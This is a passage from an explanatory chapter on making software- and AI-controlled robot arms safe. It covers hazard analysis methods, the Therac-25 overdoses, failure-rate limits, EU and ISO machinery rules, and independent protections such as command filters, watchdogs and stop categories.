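The analysts first decide what belongs to the system. For this arm, that means the program, the drive, the gripper, the parts, the power supply, the emergency stop, the person at the tray and the developer. People and power are easy to leave out because neither appears in the software's interface. But if the gripper needs electricity to stay closed, a power failure will make it drop the part even though the program sent no release command. The system also includes anyone or anything that can send commands, such as a colleague who logs in from another building or an AI agent with access to the robot's interface. The analysis should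 also cover cleaning and clearing jams, when people's hands are closest to the arm.

Next they list the harms. The arm could strike or trap a hand, drop a part on one, or wreck the fixture. A 2 kg part that falls 60 cm lands with 2 × 9.81 × 0.6 ≈ 12 joules of energy, six times that of the arm's tip at full speed. A team that considered only the arm's speed would miss the greater impact energy from a dropped part.

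The third step is to list the commands that can be unsafe and the circumstances that make each one unsafe. For example, opening the gripper is a routine command, but it is unsafe while the gripper is holding a part above somebody's hand.

For each unsafe command, the analysts then look for causes. The program may send the command because its information is wrong, for example because a position reading is only a copy of the last command, or it may send a correct command that has no effect because a cable has come loose or a brake has worn. With a learned policy or an AI agent, nobody can list all the reasons for a bad command, so it is safer to assume that the software may send any command the interface accepts, at any moment, and to ask what else would prevent the harm.

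The fifth step is to rate each entry by severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding the harm. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, gives two options for each. An injury is slight if people normally recover from it and serious if they normally do not. Exposure is seldom or frequent, and more than once every 15 minutes counts as frequent. Avoidance is possible or scarcely possible. Together, the ratings determine how reliable a protective function has to be, on a scale from level *a* to level *e*. The standard uses a branching diagram, but adding 2 points for a serious injury, 1 for frequent exposure and 1 if the harm is hard to avoid gives the same result. A total of 0 gives level *a*, and a total of 4 gives level *e*, at which the function must fail dangerously less than once in ten million hours on average.

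The analysts then choose measures in the order set by ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety. Removing the hazard by design comes first, then guards and protective devices, and finally warnings and instructions. For example, if the arm carries its parts 5 cm above the bench instead of 60 cm, a dropped part lands with about 1 joule of energy. This measure still works when the software is wrong, as long as something other than the software enforces the height.

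Last, the analysts rate each hazard again and record the remaining risk. They also need to check whether any measure has introduced a new hazard. For example, an emergency stop that cuts all power protects a hand in front of the arm, but a gripper that needs power to hold its load may then drop it on a hand underneath. The person deciding whether to enable the hardware needs the list of remaining risks more than the list of measures.

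### What three methods would find

Engineers have several methods for finding unsafe commands and their causes. One accident with the bench arm shows clearly how three of them differ. When somebody releases the emergency stop, the arm jumps to catch up with its planned motion.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the machine's parts and ask how each can fail and what the rest of the machine would then do. They would probably miss the jump, because the button, the drive and the program all did what their designers intended. FMEA is much better at finding a worn brake that lengthens every stop, or a position sensor that freezes at its last reading. Because it considers failures one at a time, it also tends to miss harm that requires two failures together.

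A fault tree starts from one harmful event and works down through its causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. "The arm strikes a hand" might require a fast movement AND a hand within reach AND a failed protection, while the fast movement might come from a wrong command OR a faulty drive. The tree shows combinations of causes, such as a worn brake that matters only when the power also fails. It can include the jump after an emergency stop only if an analyst has already thought of it, and any cause left out is in effect given a probability of zero.

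In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, analysts first draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with commands going down and feedback coming up. For this arm, the diagram would show that the emergency stop cuts the motor power but sends no signal back to the program. The analysts then ask whether each command could cause harm if it came at the wrong time, as "move" could after an emergency stop.

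STPA can produce hundreds of entries for a large system, but it gives no probabilities and little help with ranking them. It reveals the worn brake only if an analyst asks why a correct stop command might have no effect and knows how brakes wear. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, often in software. Leveson developed STPA, so this evidence comes from its advocates, but the result is plausible for machines controlled mostly by software.

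For a small machine, a team can combine STPA to list the unsafe commands, FMEA for the few parts that the protections depend on, and a small fault tree for the worst harm. The fault tree is mainly used to check whether a single fault could defeat two protections.

### Four kinds of unsafe command

STPA's four questions are easiest to follow with the arm at work.

A missing command can be dangerous. For example, a hand might enter the arm's reach while the tip is moving at 1 m/s, and the program might send no stop command. The presence signal may have frozen at "clear", or the program may be waiting for a slow policy to finish computing. The developer won't see this failure when testing with a stub that doesn't simulate people.

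The program can also send a command that it should not have sent. Examples are the jump to zero at start-up, a correct movement in the wrong units, and opening the gripper over the tray because a learned policy has misidentified a glove as the fixture.

A correct command can still be hazardous if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order. A stop command, for example, may arrive too late. With a delay of 200 ms, the arm takes 0.4 s and 30 cm to stop from 1 m/s. A hand approaching at 2 m/s covers another 80 cm in that time, so a sensor would have to detect it 1.1 m from the tip, which is more than the arm's reach. If the arm moves at 0.25 m/s, the required distance falls to 56 cm. The order is wrong if the program opens the gripper before the part rests in the fixture, or releases the joint brakes before the motors carry the load.

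The last question is whether a command that has to last for a certain time could end too soon or continue too long. The gripper may stop applying its closing force while the part is still in the air. If the program crashes, the drive may keep repeating the last speed command. A pushing command may continue after the part has met an obstacle, such as a finger.

The completed table has one row for each kind of command, with separate rows for stopping too soon and continuing too long. The letters are the ISO 13849-1 performance levels before any risk-reduction measures.

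| Unsafe command | Possible cause | Rating | Measure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not given: no stop when a hand enters the reach at 1 m/s | Presence signal frozen at "clear" | Serious, frequent, hard to avoid: *e* | Separate sensor that stops the arm; 0.25 m/s while the area is open | Slow contact; a hand outside the sensor's view |
| Given wrongly: jump to zero at start-up | First command ignores the measured position | Serious, seldom, hard to avoid: *d* | Compare the first command with the measurement; nobody within reach at start-up | A wrong position reading |
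| Wrong order: gripper opens before the part rests in the fixture | Copied feedback shows a completed movement | Serious, seldom, hard to avoid: *d* | Contact switch in the fixture must close first | A switch stuck closed |
| Stopped too soon: grip ends above the tray | Power cut | Serious, frequent, hard to avoid: *e* | Carry parts at 5 cm; gripper held closed by a spring | A short fall; somebody must free the part by hand |
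| Continued too long: arm keeps pushing after contact | Controller tries to remove an error it cannot remove | Slight, frequent, hard to avoid: *c* | Limit on motor current | Pressure up to the limit |

On the stub, all five rows look like normal operation. The ratings depend on facts that are not in the program, such as how often someone refills the tray, and they change with the design. At 0.25 m/s a person has a better chance of moving away, so the first row's rating drops from *e* to *d*. If the gripper is also blunt and padded, so that only slight injuries are likely, the rating drops to *b*. Refilling the tray from outside the arm's reach would also reduce exposure.

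### Therac-25

A careful hazard analysis can still leave out the most dangerous component. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how this happened with a machine for treating cancer.

The Therac-25, a linear accelerator made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter then spread and weakened the X-rays. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the equipment for each type of treatment into the beam's path. The central hazard was therefore that the strong beam could come on without the target and filter in place.

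On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks guarded the machine. The computer only added convenience to hardware that could work without it. For the Therac-25, AECL gave the software more responsibility for safety and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protections. One programmer wrote the software over several years, and parts of it came from the older machines.

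AECL did a fault tree safety analysis in March 1983. In the final report, it assumed that extensive testing "on a hardware simulator" and in the field had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any remaining errors from the analysis. It also assumed that software does not wear out, and that computer errors come from faulty components or from random disturbances such as radiation. The tree did contain the right events, but AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode" without justifying either number in the report.

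The analysts identified the danger but assigned it a probability so small that nobody needed to act on it. The assumption about testing was also weak. AECL's quality assurance manager later testified that the company had done only a "small amount" of software testing on a simulator and mostly tested the complete system. He told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

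AECL installed eleven machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses.

The first was a woman in Marietta, Georgia, who felt intense heat during treatment. The clinic's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads; a normal dose is about 200. She lost a breast and the use of her arm. Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped five times, displaying "no dose" each time. The operator pressed the key to proceed after each of the first four stops, which was standard practice because the machine often stopped for harmless reasons. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

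AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault. Its engineers suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, redesigned the switch and announced that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". That figure could apply only to the switch, which nobody had shown to be the cause. A consultant for the clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one at the time.

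In December 1985, a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, overdosed a woman, who developed striped burns. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed she had been overdosed, partly because of the improvement claimed for the machine. AECL replied to the hospital that the machine could not have caused the damage.

The cause began to emerge after an accident in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. An experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about 8 seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed the correction because the operator finished it within that time. The software then positioned the turntable for one treatment and set some parameters for the other. The overdose saturated the detectors, so the display showed only 6 of the 202 requested units of radiation, and the operator therefore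 pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations of the accident gave a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient died five months after the accident.

Engineers tested the machine for a day and found nothing, and the clinic returned it to service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction while treating a second patient, who died within a month. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could reproduce the error at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. A simulator would have been unlikely to reveal the fault without a practised typist, however many hours it ran.

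The last overdose, in Yakima in January 1987, came from a different programming error. The beam came on while the turntable was in a position meant only for aiming the beam with a lamp. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications related to the overdose. AECL's quality assurance manager said that changes planned after the Tyler accidents, but not yet installed, would have prevented this one.

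The best evidence about what was missing comes from the Therac-20. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his machine blew fuses up to three times a week whenever new students arrived, then worked for months without trouble. The students edited the settings in unusual ways, which triggered the same programming error as in Tyler. The independent circuits kept the beam off, so the error blew fuses but injured nobody. This illustrates Leveson and Turner's point that safety is "a quality of the system in which the software is used".

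AECL's second analysis, after the recall, was much better. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the company used FMEA to look for single failures and fault trees to look for combinations of failures, and had an outside consultant inspect the code that controlled the most dangerous functions. The inspection found no way for the functions that controlled beam scanning and energy selection to produce a wrong result, but the code was too complex for the consultant to have much confidence in it. AECL therefore added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. This was the right response to an inconclusive inspection, whereas in 1983 the company had treated a lack of known errors as a reason to leave software out of the analysis.

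### Can anyone give a software fault a probability?

AECL still needed a number for software in the fault trees of its second analysis, and it chose a "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the machine's history. Engineers have long disagreed about whether such numbers are meaningful.

The objection to using a single figure for all software errors is that software doesn't fail the way hardware does. Engineers can measure how quickly a motor wears out by testing many similar motors, but a program either contains a particular error or doesn't, and if it does, it fails every time the same inputs and timing recur. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* compares the single figure to giving every kind of car failure the same rate. Leveson and Turner add that analysts tend to exclude whatever is hard to quantify, even when it matters more than what they include. They quote William Ruckelshaus,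 who twice led the US Environmental Protection Agency, as saying that risk data can be made to support any conclusion "if you torture it long enough".

But an error that always occurs under certain conditions still has a frequency if those conditions vary. Operators in Tyler sometimes corrected a typing mistake within 8 seconds, and how often they did so determined how often the error mattered. AECL's later figure could also be right as an average. At 10⁻⁴ per hour, six overdoses correspond to 60,000 hours of operation, or about 5,500 hours for each of the eleven machines, which is at least plausible for two or three years of clinical use.

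Borger's fuses show the limit of this defence. The same program on the same machine failed several times a week with new students but ran for months without failure with experienced staff. A failure rate therefore applies to a program in a particular use, and may be worthless when the use changes. Liu and Thapa Magar's results with a turned camera and late commands showed the same for learned policies.

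Testing also sets a limit on how small a number anyone can justify. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). That probability falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3, so a test without failures supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that

λ < 3/*T*

If the Therac-25 had no failures in its 2,700 hours, the bound is about 10⁻³ per hour. To support 10⁻¹¹ per hour, AECL would have needed 3 × 10¹¹ hours, or 34 million years. Leveson and Turner do not give the unit of AECL's figure, but it is no more plausible as a probability per treatment. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients in the two years before its first accident. If each had about 30 sessions, the clinic's two overdoses came in roughly 15,000 treatments, or about one in 7,500. This rate comes from one unlucky clinic, but it is more than ten million times the probability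 that AECL gave for selecting the wrong energy.

The bound is useful for modest claims. If a learned policy completes 300 varied trials without an unsafe contact, testers can say that its rate of unsafe contact is probably below 1% in those conditions. That is not enough to call it safe beside a person all day, since an arm that makes 1,000 movements a day would make ten unsafe contacts at a rate of 1%.

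The worst mistakes come from multiplying small probabilities as if they were independent. Suppose the arm's program sends a dangerously fast command with a probability of 10⁻⁴ in any hour, and a separate speed limiter is out of order one time in a thousand. If the two faults are independent, the arm moves dangerously fast with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the limiter is a function in the same program, one error may both send the command and disable the limiter, and the probability could be close to 10⁻⁴, a thousand times higher, even though the fault tree looks the same.

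Analysts can use fault trees without settling the dispute by setting the probability of a software fault to 1 and recalculating the result. In the example with a separate limiter, the result becomes 10⁻³ per hour. The arm's safety therefore depends almost entirely on the limiter, and the team should improve it or add a second protection. AECL's later FMEA was similarly cautious. When software started a fault, the analysts did not count on other software to limit its effects.

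Assuming that the software always fails is too pessimistic for some machines. Such an analysis is no use for an aircraft that cannot fly without its software, so the designers have to argue for its safety from the quality of the development process instead. The assumption has few drawbacks for a bench arm, which can usually stop without hurting anyone. ISO 13849-1 makes a related distinction between hardware, to which its failure rates apply, and software, which it covers mainly with rules about how developers specify, write and test it.

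### What the rules require

ISO 12100:2010 sets out much the same procedure as the one above. The designer determines the machine's limits, identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, and reduces them. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. Both parts call for a risk assessment. A team that buys a certified arm and puts it on a bench with its own gripper is doing the work that Part 2 assigns to an integrator. The manufacturer's assessment does not cover that gripper or the person at the tray.

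These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. They also give limited guidance on controllers that learn. The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 has no separate rules for such controllers. A companion report from 2021, ISO/TR 22100-5, explains how to include machine learning in the assessment, but only where the machine stays within specified limits, and it leaves out safety systems that use AI. ISO 10218 draws on ISO 13849-1 and a related standard, IEC 62061, for the reliability of safety functions. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, observes that neither was "designed for non-deterministic logic", since both were written for behaviour that engineers can define, trace and repeat. A frozen policy may well give repeatable outputs, but its behaviour is still hard to define and trace because nobody has written down what it should do for every camera image.

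European Union law requires manufacturers to do this analysis. The 2006 Machinery Directive already requires a risk assessment, and Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 will replace the directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation was first published with the date 14 January, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* corrected. An amendment in July 2026 left the corrected date unchanged, and a webinar notice from the Swedish research institute RISE, *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, still gave that date in autumn 2026.

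The regulation is more specific about learning machines than the standards are. The manufacturer's assessment must include hazards that could arise as the machine's "self-evolving behaviour" develops in foreseeable ways. The control system must not make such a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. CEMA, which represents makers of agricultural machinery, notes that manufacturers must arrange to store data each time safety software makes a decision. If machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping the arm, an independent body must assess that function.

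The term "self-evolving" can reasonably be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, it excludes a policy that no longer changes after training. Intertek takes the broad view that the evolution happened during training and appears in operation, which would put most machine-learning components under the stricter rules. Ordinary usage favours the narrow reading, but the broad one fits the reason for the rule better, because a frozen network is no easier to inspect than one that is still learning. A manufacturer that plans for the narrow reading may be unable to sell its machine, whereas planning for the broad one risks paying for an unnecessary assessment.

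For the bench arm, much depends on whether the learned component performs the safety function. If a policy only plans movements and a conventional sensor stops the arm when somebody approaches, the policy does not perform that function, but the risk assessment still has to cover its movements. If the arm instead relies on a trained camera system to detect people, that system performs the safety function.

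In the July 2026 amendment, the European Union moved machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery rules have their own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

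Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years, because standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake, with no record to show why. Their concern about missing law is fair, but the decision to move machinery is only part of the reason for the wait. The same amendment also postponed the AI Act's own requirements for AI in products to the same day in August 2028. In addition, the Machinery Regulation's rules on risk assessment, self-evolving behaviour and stored safety data apply from January 2027, and the rules on stored data are directly relevant to the missing record in the forklift example.

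If a laboratory employs the person who refills the tray, EU law on safety at work requires it to assess the risks to that person, even when its research arm is exempt from the Machinery Regulation.

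## Protections that do not depend on the control software

The measures in the bench arm's hazard table range from a spring in the gripper to a comparison inside the program. All of them reduce the risk while the software works. The best way to rank them is by how much protection remains when the software crashes, hangs or sends the worst command that the interface accepts.

### Five kinds of protection, from strongest to weakest

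The strongest protection is to give the machine less energy or less reach. If the bench arm's gearing limits the tip to 0.25 m/s, the tip has at most 0.125 joules of kinetic energy, whatever commands the program sends. A steel block bolted beside the shoulder can keep the arm away from the developer's end of the bench. Neither measure needs power, a sensor or a correct configuration file, but a longer or heavier gripper can make both inadequate.

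OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes two kinds of "force-limited" robot. Some have too little speed or payload to injure anyone. Others are strong enough to injure people and depend on torque sensors and safety logic to slow or stop them in time. A buyer needs to ask which kind a robot is, because the second kind can injure someone if its sensors or safety logic fail.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an interlocked gate to prevent hazardous movement from starting while the gate is open, and to trigger a stop when somebody opens it. The loss of any one component must also stop the machine or keep it from starting. For example, if the interlock circuit carries current only while the gate is closed, a broken wire has the same effect as opening the gate. The Therac-25's predecessor had mechanical interlocks that worked independently of the software, but AECL did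 not carry all of them over to the Therac-25.

If somebody can reach the danger zone before the movement ends, the regulation also requires the gate to stay locked until it is safe. Suppose the bench arm's gate switch acts directly on the brakes. The arm then stops from 1 m/s in 0.2 s, during which a hand moving at 2 m/s covers 40 cm, so a gate less than 40 cm from the arm's reach needs a lock. If the stop signal went through the software, the 200 ms delay would increase that distance to 80 cm.

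Safety-rated stops and limits, which run in the drive or in a separate safety controller, rank third. They are built to a stated level of reliability, such as those in ISO 13849-1. They still work when commands from the main program are wrong, late or missing, but not when their own settings are wrong. OSHA advises that a separate safety function monitor the speed whenever low speed serves as a safety measure, so a line in the arm's program that sets the speed to 0.25 m/s is not enough.

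Checks in a separate process rank fourth. If the controller crashes, the process keeps running and can still block a command or trigger a stop. However, if both run on the same computer, they share its power supply and operating system, and either can slow the other down when busy. *Physical AI* lists reserved memory bandwidth and separate real-time controllers as ways to isolate the checks.

Checks in the controller are the weakest protection. They catch a bad target from a planner or a learned policy, but they stop working when the controller stops. They are also easy to turn off. In ros2_control, the parameter `enforce_command_limits` governs the limits for all the hardware, and the line `<limits enable="false"/>` removes them from one joint. The program prints the active limits at startup, and this message is worth reading because some limits may be missing. The joint in the documentation's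 example has limits on position, speed and effort but none on acceleration or deceleration.

| Protection on the bench arm | Faults it survives | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Gearing that caps the speed; a bolted stop | Any software fault; loss of power | A longer or heavier tool; somebody removing the stop |
| Gate switch wired to the brakes | Any software fault; a broken wire | A taped-down switch; a gate too close to the arm |
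| Safety-rated speed limit and stop | Wrong, late or missing commands | Wrong settings; a load that falls when power goes |
| Command filter in a separate process | A crash of the controller; invalid commands | Failure of the shared computer; a second route to the motor |
| Limit inside the controller | A bad target from a planner or policy | A crash; one edited line of configuration |

The emergency stop button is hard to place in this ranking because its circuit can be independent of all software, but somebody has to press it. If that person takes half a second to react, the tip travels 50 cm at 1 m/s before the stop begins. The Machinery Regulation accordingly treats emergency stops as a backup to other protections, not a substitute for them.

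### A command filter, step by step

A command filter checks each command from the program that chooses movements before it reaches the driver that carries them out. UniLabSim runs these checks in a fixed order, and a few examples of bad commands show why the order matters.

The first check rejects commands with the wrong number of values, the wrong data type, or values that are infinite or not a number (NaN). It has to come first because NaN may pass later comparisons undetected. After a rejection, the filter should keep its last safe target, since substituting zero would command a movement. A rejected command should not reset the watchdog, because a program that sends only NaN would then keep it from timing out.

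The second check clamps each joint's target to its permitted range. Suppose the shoulder may turn 2 radians either way, and the program sends 30 because it gives the angle in degrees instead of radians. Clamping reduces the target to 2 radians, so the arm moves toward the end of its range instead of the intended 0.52 radians. Rejecting a target far outside the range and reporting a fault is safer than clamping it.

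A range clamp also does nothing about speed near the end of travel. The falling speed limits that Franka Robotics sets there leave the joint enough room to brake. Leaving out a safety offset in the company's formula, the highest speed from which a joint can stop within a distance *d* is

*v* = √(2*ad*)

The bench arm decelerates at 5 m/s², so its tip may move at up to 1 m/s when it is 10 cm from the end, but only up to 0.5 m/s at 2.5 cm.

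The third check limits the change from one command to the next. With a limit of 0.02 radians, the sudden first movement of 1.2 radians takes

1.2 ÷ 0.02 = 60 commands

which at 50 commands a second is 1.2 seconds. The tip moves at 1 m/s instead of the 60 m/s that the original command required. Somebody nearby may now have time to step back, though 1 m/s is still the arm's full speed and the movement is still unwanted. A limit of 0.005 radians would hold the tip to 0.25 m/s and stretch the movement to 4.8 seconds.

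A fourth check limits the change per second, measured by the clock. It is needed because the speed that a per-command limit permits depends on how many commands arrive. If a developer speeds up the loop to 1,000 commands a second and keeps the 0.02 radian limit, the permitted speed rises from 1 to 20 rad/s. A network that stalls and then delivers ten delayed commands together can also briefly raise the permitted speed.

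The last protection is the watchdog. A 100 ms timeout lets the bench arm miss five commands and adds 10 cm of travel at 1 m/s, or 2.5 cm at 0.25 m/s, before any stop begins. If the drive runs the watchdog and brakes at once, the arm needs another 10 cm to stop from full speed. If the stop also has to pass through the 200 ms delay, the total distance from full speed is 40 cm.

A shorter timeout reduces how far the arm can travel after commands stop, but it makes false alarms more likely, and people who see several false alarms a day tend to lengthen the timeout or remove it. The team should measure the longest gap between commands in normal running and check whether a timeout longer than that gap keeps the travel within the limit set by the hazard analysis. If no such timeout does, the arm has to move more slowly.

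The watchdog also has to check that commands are new, not just that messages arrive on time, because a communication process may keep resending the last command after the policy has frozen. *Physical AI* recommends that an independent mechanism authorise each action according to its freshness as well as whether it is permissible. The mechanism can test freshness if the policy's own computation sets a sequence number or timestamp on each command.

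UniLabSim adds a stop button and a monitor that reports a fault when the robot's body tilts too far, which matters for walking machines. It recommends testing the filter alone before connecting it to a policy and a motor. One test sends an out-of-range target and checks that the filter clamps it to the limits in the configuration file. This doesn't show that the limits are correct, so somebody still has to compare them with the physical arm. Another test cuts off the policy mid-run to see whether the controller enters its safe state. UniLabSim's prototype, which runs in simulation, clips and smooths joint targets but is not a production safety loop.

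### Should the limit start from the last command or the measured position?

A limit of 0.02 radians per command has to be measured from a reference point. A filter that uses the last command as that point can miss the jump at startup and can fail again during a job.

If the arm's tip catches on a clamp while the program continues its planned movement, the filter still accepts every command, because each is 0.02 radians beyond the previous one and within the limit. After one second, the command is 1 radian ahead of the joint. If the controller applies 200 newton-metres per radian of error and the motor can supply that much, the tip pushes on the clamp with 200 newtons. When the clamp gives way, the arm lunges toward a target about a metre away.

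Measuring from the joint's actual position prevents this, because the command is never more than 0.02 radians from that position. *Add safety limits on relative action target (#373)*, a change to Hugging Face's LeRobot library, uses this method. But the method slows the arm. With a gain of 10 per second, an error of 0.02 radians produces a speed of only 0.2 rad/s, so a movement of 1.2 radians takes about 6 seconds instead of 1.2 seconds.

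It can also drop a load. The load-bearing joint described earlier needs an error of 0.05 radians to produce the 10 newton-metres that hold its load up. A limit of 0.02 radians from the measured position allows only 4 newton-metres. The joint sinks, the filter sets its next limit from the lower position, and the joint keeps sinking.

ROS developers have switched more than once between basing limits on past commands and basing them on the actual position. According to ROS's *Changelog for package joint_limits_interface*, they switched to past commands because feedback was too slow. One robot with an acceleration limit of 15 rad/s² on each wheel could not reach 2 rad/s². ROS's *Changelog for package joint_limits*, for the newer version of the framework, records a change to the actual position in January 2025 and a return to the previous command for position control in April. A team that updated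 its software between those dates could have changed how its arm behaved at a limit without editing the limit.

For the bench arm, combining the two methods works better than using either alone. The filter measures each step from the last command, sets that command correctly at startup, and separately stops the arm if the gap between the commanded and measured positions grows too large. At 1 rad/s and a gain of 10 per second, the joint normally lags by 0.1 radians, so the limit on the gap has to be larger, perhaps 0.15 radians. An arm that caught on the clamp would then reach the limit about 50 ms later.

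### Starting disabled and disarming after a crash

When the computer starts, the control program has not yet read the joints' positions, and its variables may hold defaults left over from the stub. Motor outputs should therefore start disabled and stay disabled until the program has a fresh measurement, a first command that agrees with the arm's actual state, and a running watchdog. The circuit should keep them disabled independently of the program, for example with a resistor that holds the drive's enable input off unless a signal turns it on.

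A person should then have to enable the motors deliberately. The Machinery Regulation requires a voluntary action to start a machine and, generally, to restart it after any stop. Automatic machines may restart by themselves only if this creates no hazard. Releasing an emergency stop must permit a restart but not cause one, and the return of power or of a network connection must not start the machine unexpectedly. If the program restarts itself after an error and also enables the motors, the arm can move before anyone has looked at it.

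Disarming, which means disabling the motors, has to work even after the driver crashes, because that is when it is most needed. A crash can close the driver's connection to the hardware and erase the settings in its memory. *How to Implement Safety Callbacks*, in the Beam Bots framework's documentation, therefore requires a disarm routine that uses nothing from the driver's process. At startup, the driver registers the information needed to reach the hardware, such as a pin number or a network address. The disarm routine receives only that information and opens a new connection.

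BB's sample test arms the robot, kills the process that controls the actuator and then checks that disarming still succeeds. It tests the software well, but it uses mock hardware, so it cannot reveal a serial port that stays locked after the crash. The team should repeat the test on the real drive, with the arm supported. They should also test a process that hangs without dying, because it may keep the port locked.

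If disarming fails, the robot enters an error state and somebody has to intervene by hand. Each disarm routine has up to 5 seconds to finish, and in that time an arm moving at 1 m/s could travel 5 m if it had the room. The routine is useful for leaving the machine in a known condition, but it cannot replace a watchdog in the drive that acts within 100 ms and still works when the computer has lost power.

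### Heartbeats, acknowledgements and the word "mute"

When one computer determines whether a machine may move and another controls the machine, the link between them is part of the protection. NVIDIA's *HIL Architecture* describes such a link in a hardware-in-the-loop test of a warehouse safety system. One computer simulates a warehouse and its cameras, and a real safety computer analyses the images and sends back decisions about a forklift.

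The command `MUTE` allows the forklift to operate, and `UNMUTE` prevents it. These names follow the machine-safety meaning of muting, which is temporarily suspending a protective device. A programmer unfamiliar with the term could easily take `MUTE` to mean "silence the machine" and write a driver that reverses the two commands. An emulator written by the same programmer would contain the same error, so testing the driver against it would not reveal the problem. Names such as `MOTION_PERMITTED` and `MOTION_FORBIDDEN` would remove the ambiguity. If the names are fixed, testers should send each command and watch what the machine does.

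The safety computer sends a heartbeat message every five seconds to confirm that the link is alive. It logs a warning if a packet goes unacknowledged for more than three seconds. It does not resend that packet, but it sends its current decision again later. These intervals are fine for monitoring a test but would be much too long for stopping a vehicle, since a forklift at 2 m/s covers 10 m between heartbeats.

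An acknowledgement confirms that the packet arrived, but not that anything stopped, because the receiving program only returns a copy of the packet. The simulated forklift in this test does not respond to the safety commands. It follows a fixed path while an indicator in the scene displays the decision. NVIDIA states this and warns against quoting a result as though the test had covered the forklift's response.

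A real machine is safer if its permission to move expires. The safety computer sends "motion permitted" several times a second, and the drive stops when it has received no valid permission for, say, 100 ms. A cut cable, a crashed computer or a wrong network address then stops the machine, whereas any of these faults would leave it running if the safety computer only sent "stop" when necessary.

### Is stopping always safe?

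A watchdog, an interlock and a disarm routine are useful only if someone has chosen a suitable state for the hardware to enter. For the bench arm, stopping is usually right, but there are several ways to stop. A robot manual's *Glossaries* defines two. In a category 0 stop, the power goes off at once and each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path. In a category 1 stop, the motors stay on while the arm brakes along the path, and the power goes off once the arm has stopped or after one second.

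A category 0 stop works despite more faults because it does not rely on the motor control. A category 1 stop is gentler but relies on that control throughout the stop, so the time limit matters. OSHA describes a third kind, category 2, which leaves the power on while a safety function checks that the arm stays still. This suits an arm that needs power to hold a part, but the arm can still drop the part if the power later fails.

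A fast stop can also cause harm through the machine's load. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which a Franka arm carried a container of water. When the controller ignored the motion of the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. The result comes from one trajectory, but it shows that a gentler stop can require braking only 0.14 seconds earlier. If the water is boiling and a person steps into the path too late for the gentler stop, the controller must either brake hard and spill the water or brake gently and hit the person.

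The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and allows it to trigger protective movements where necessary. The machine must also not drop any part it is holding when the power or the network connection fails. UniLabSim's stop button turns off the torque instantly, whatever the robot is doing. That is reasonable for a robot hanging from a safety frame, but a free-standing humanoid would fall over, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button.

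The bench arm needs different responses to different events. If a hand enters its path, the arm should brake as hard as possible. If it has already pinned the hand against the bench, locked brakes would keep the hand trapped, so the arm should release the pressure or back away slowly. If its position sensor has failed, backing away is dangerous because the program no longer has a reliable position for the arm, so the brakes should hold it until somebody comes. That person must be able to release the brakes by hand without dropping the arm.

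### A robot that lifts a mannequin out of bed

When a robot lifts a patient, stopping halfway may be one of the worst outcomes. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot called AIREC in simulation to lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair. They tested the physical robot on a medical mannequin that was 155 cm tall but weighed only 15 kg, with its wrists and knees loosely wrapped. AIREC completed the transfer without human help during the movement, which the researchers believe no humanoid had done before. The robot replayed recorded movements, so it did not react to the mannequin, and the same recording sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

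The real robot's controller differed from the simulated one. In simulation, each joint's torque followed a simple law,

torque = *K*ₚ × (commanded angle − actual angle) − *K*d × joint speed

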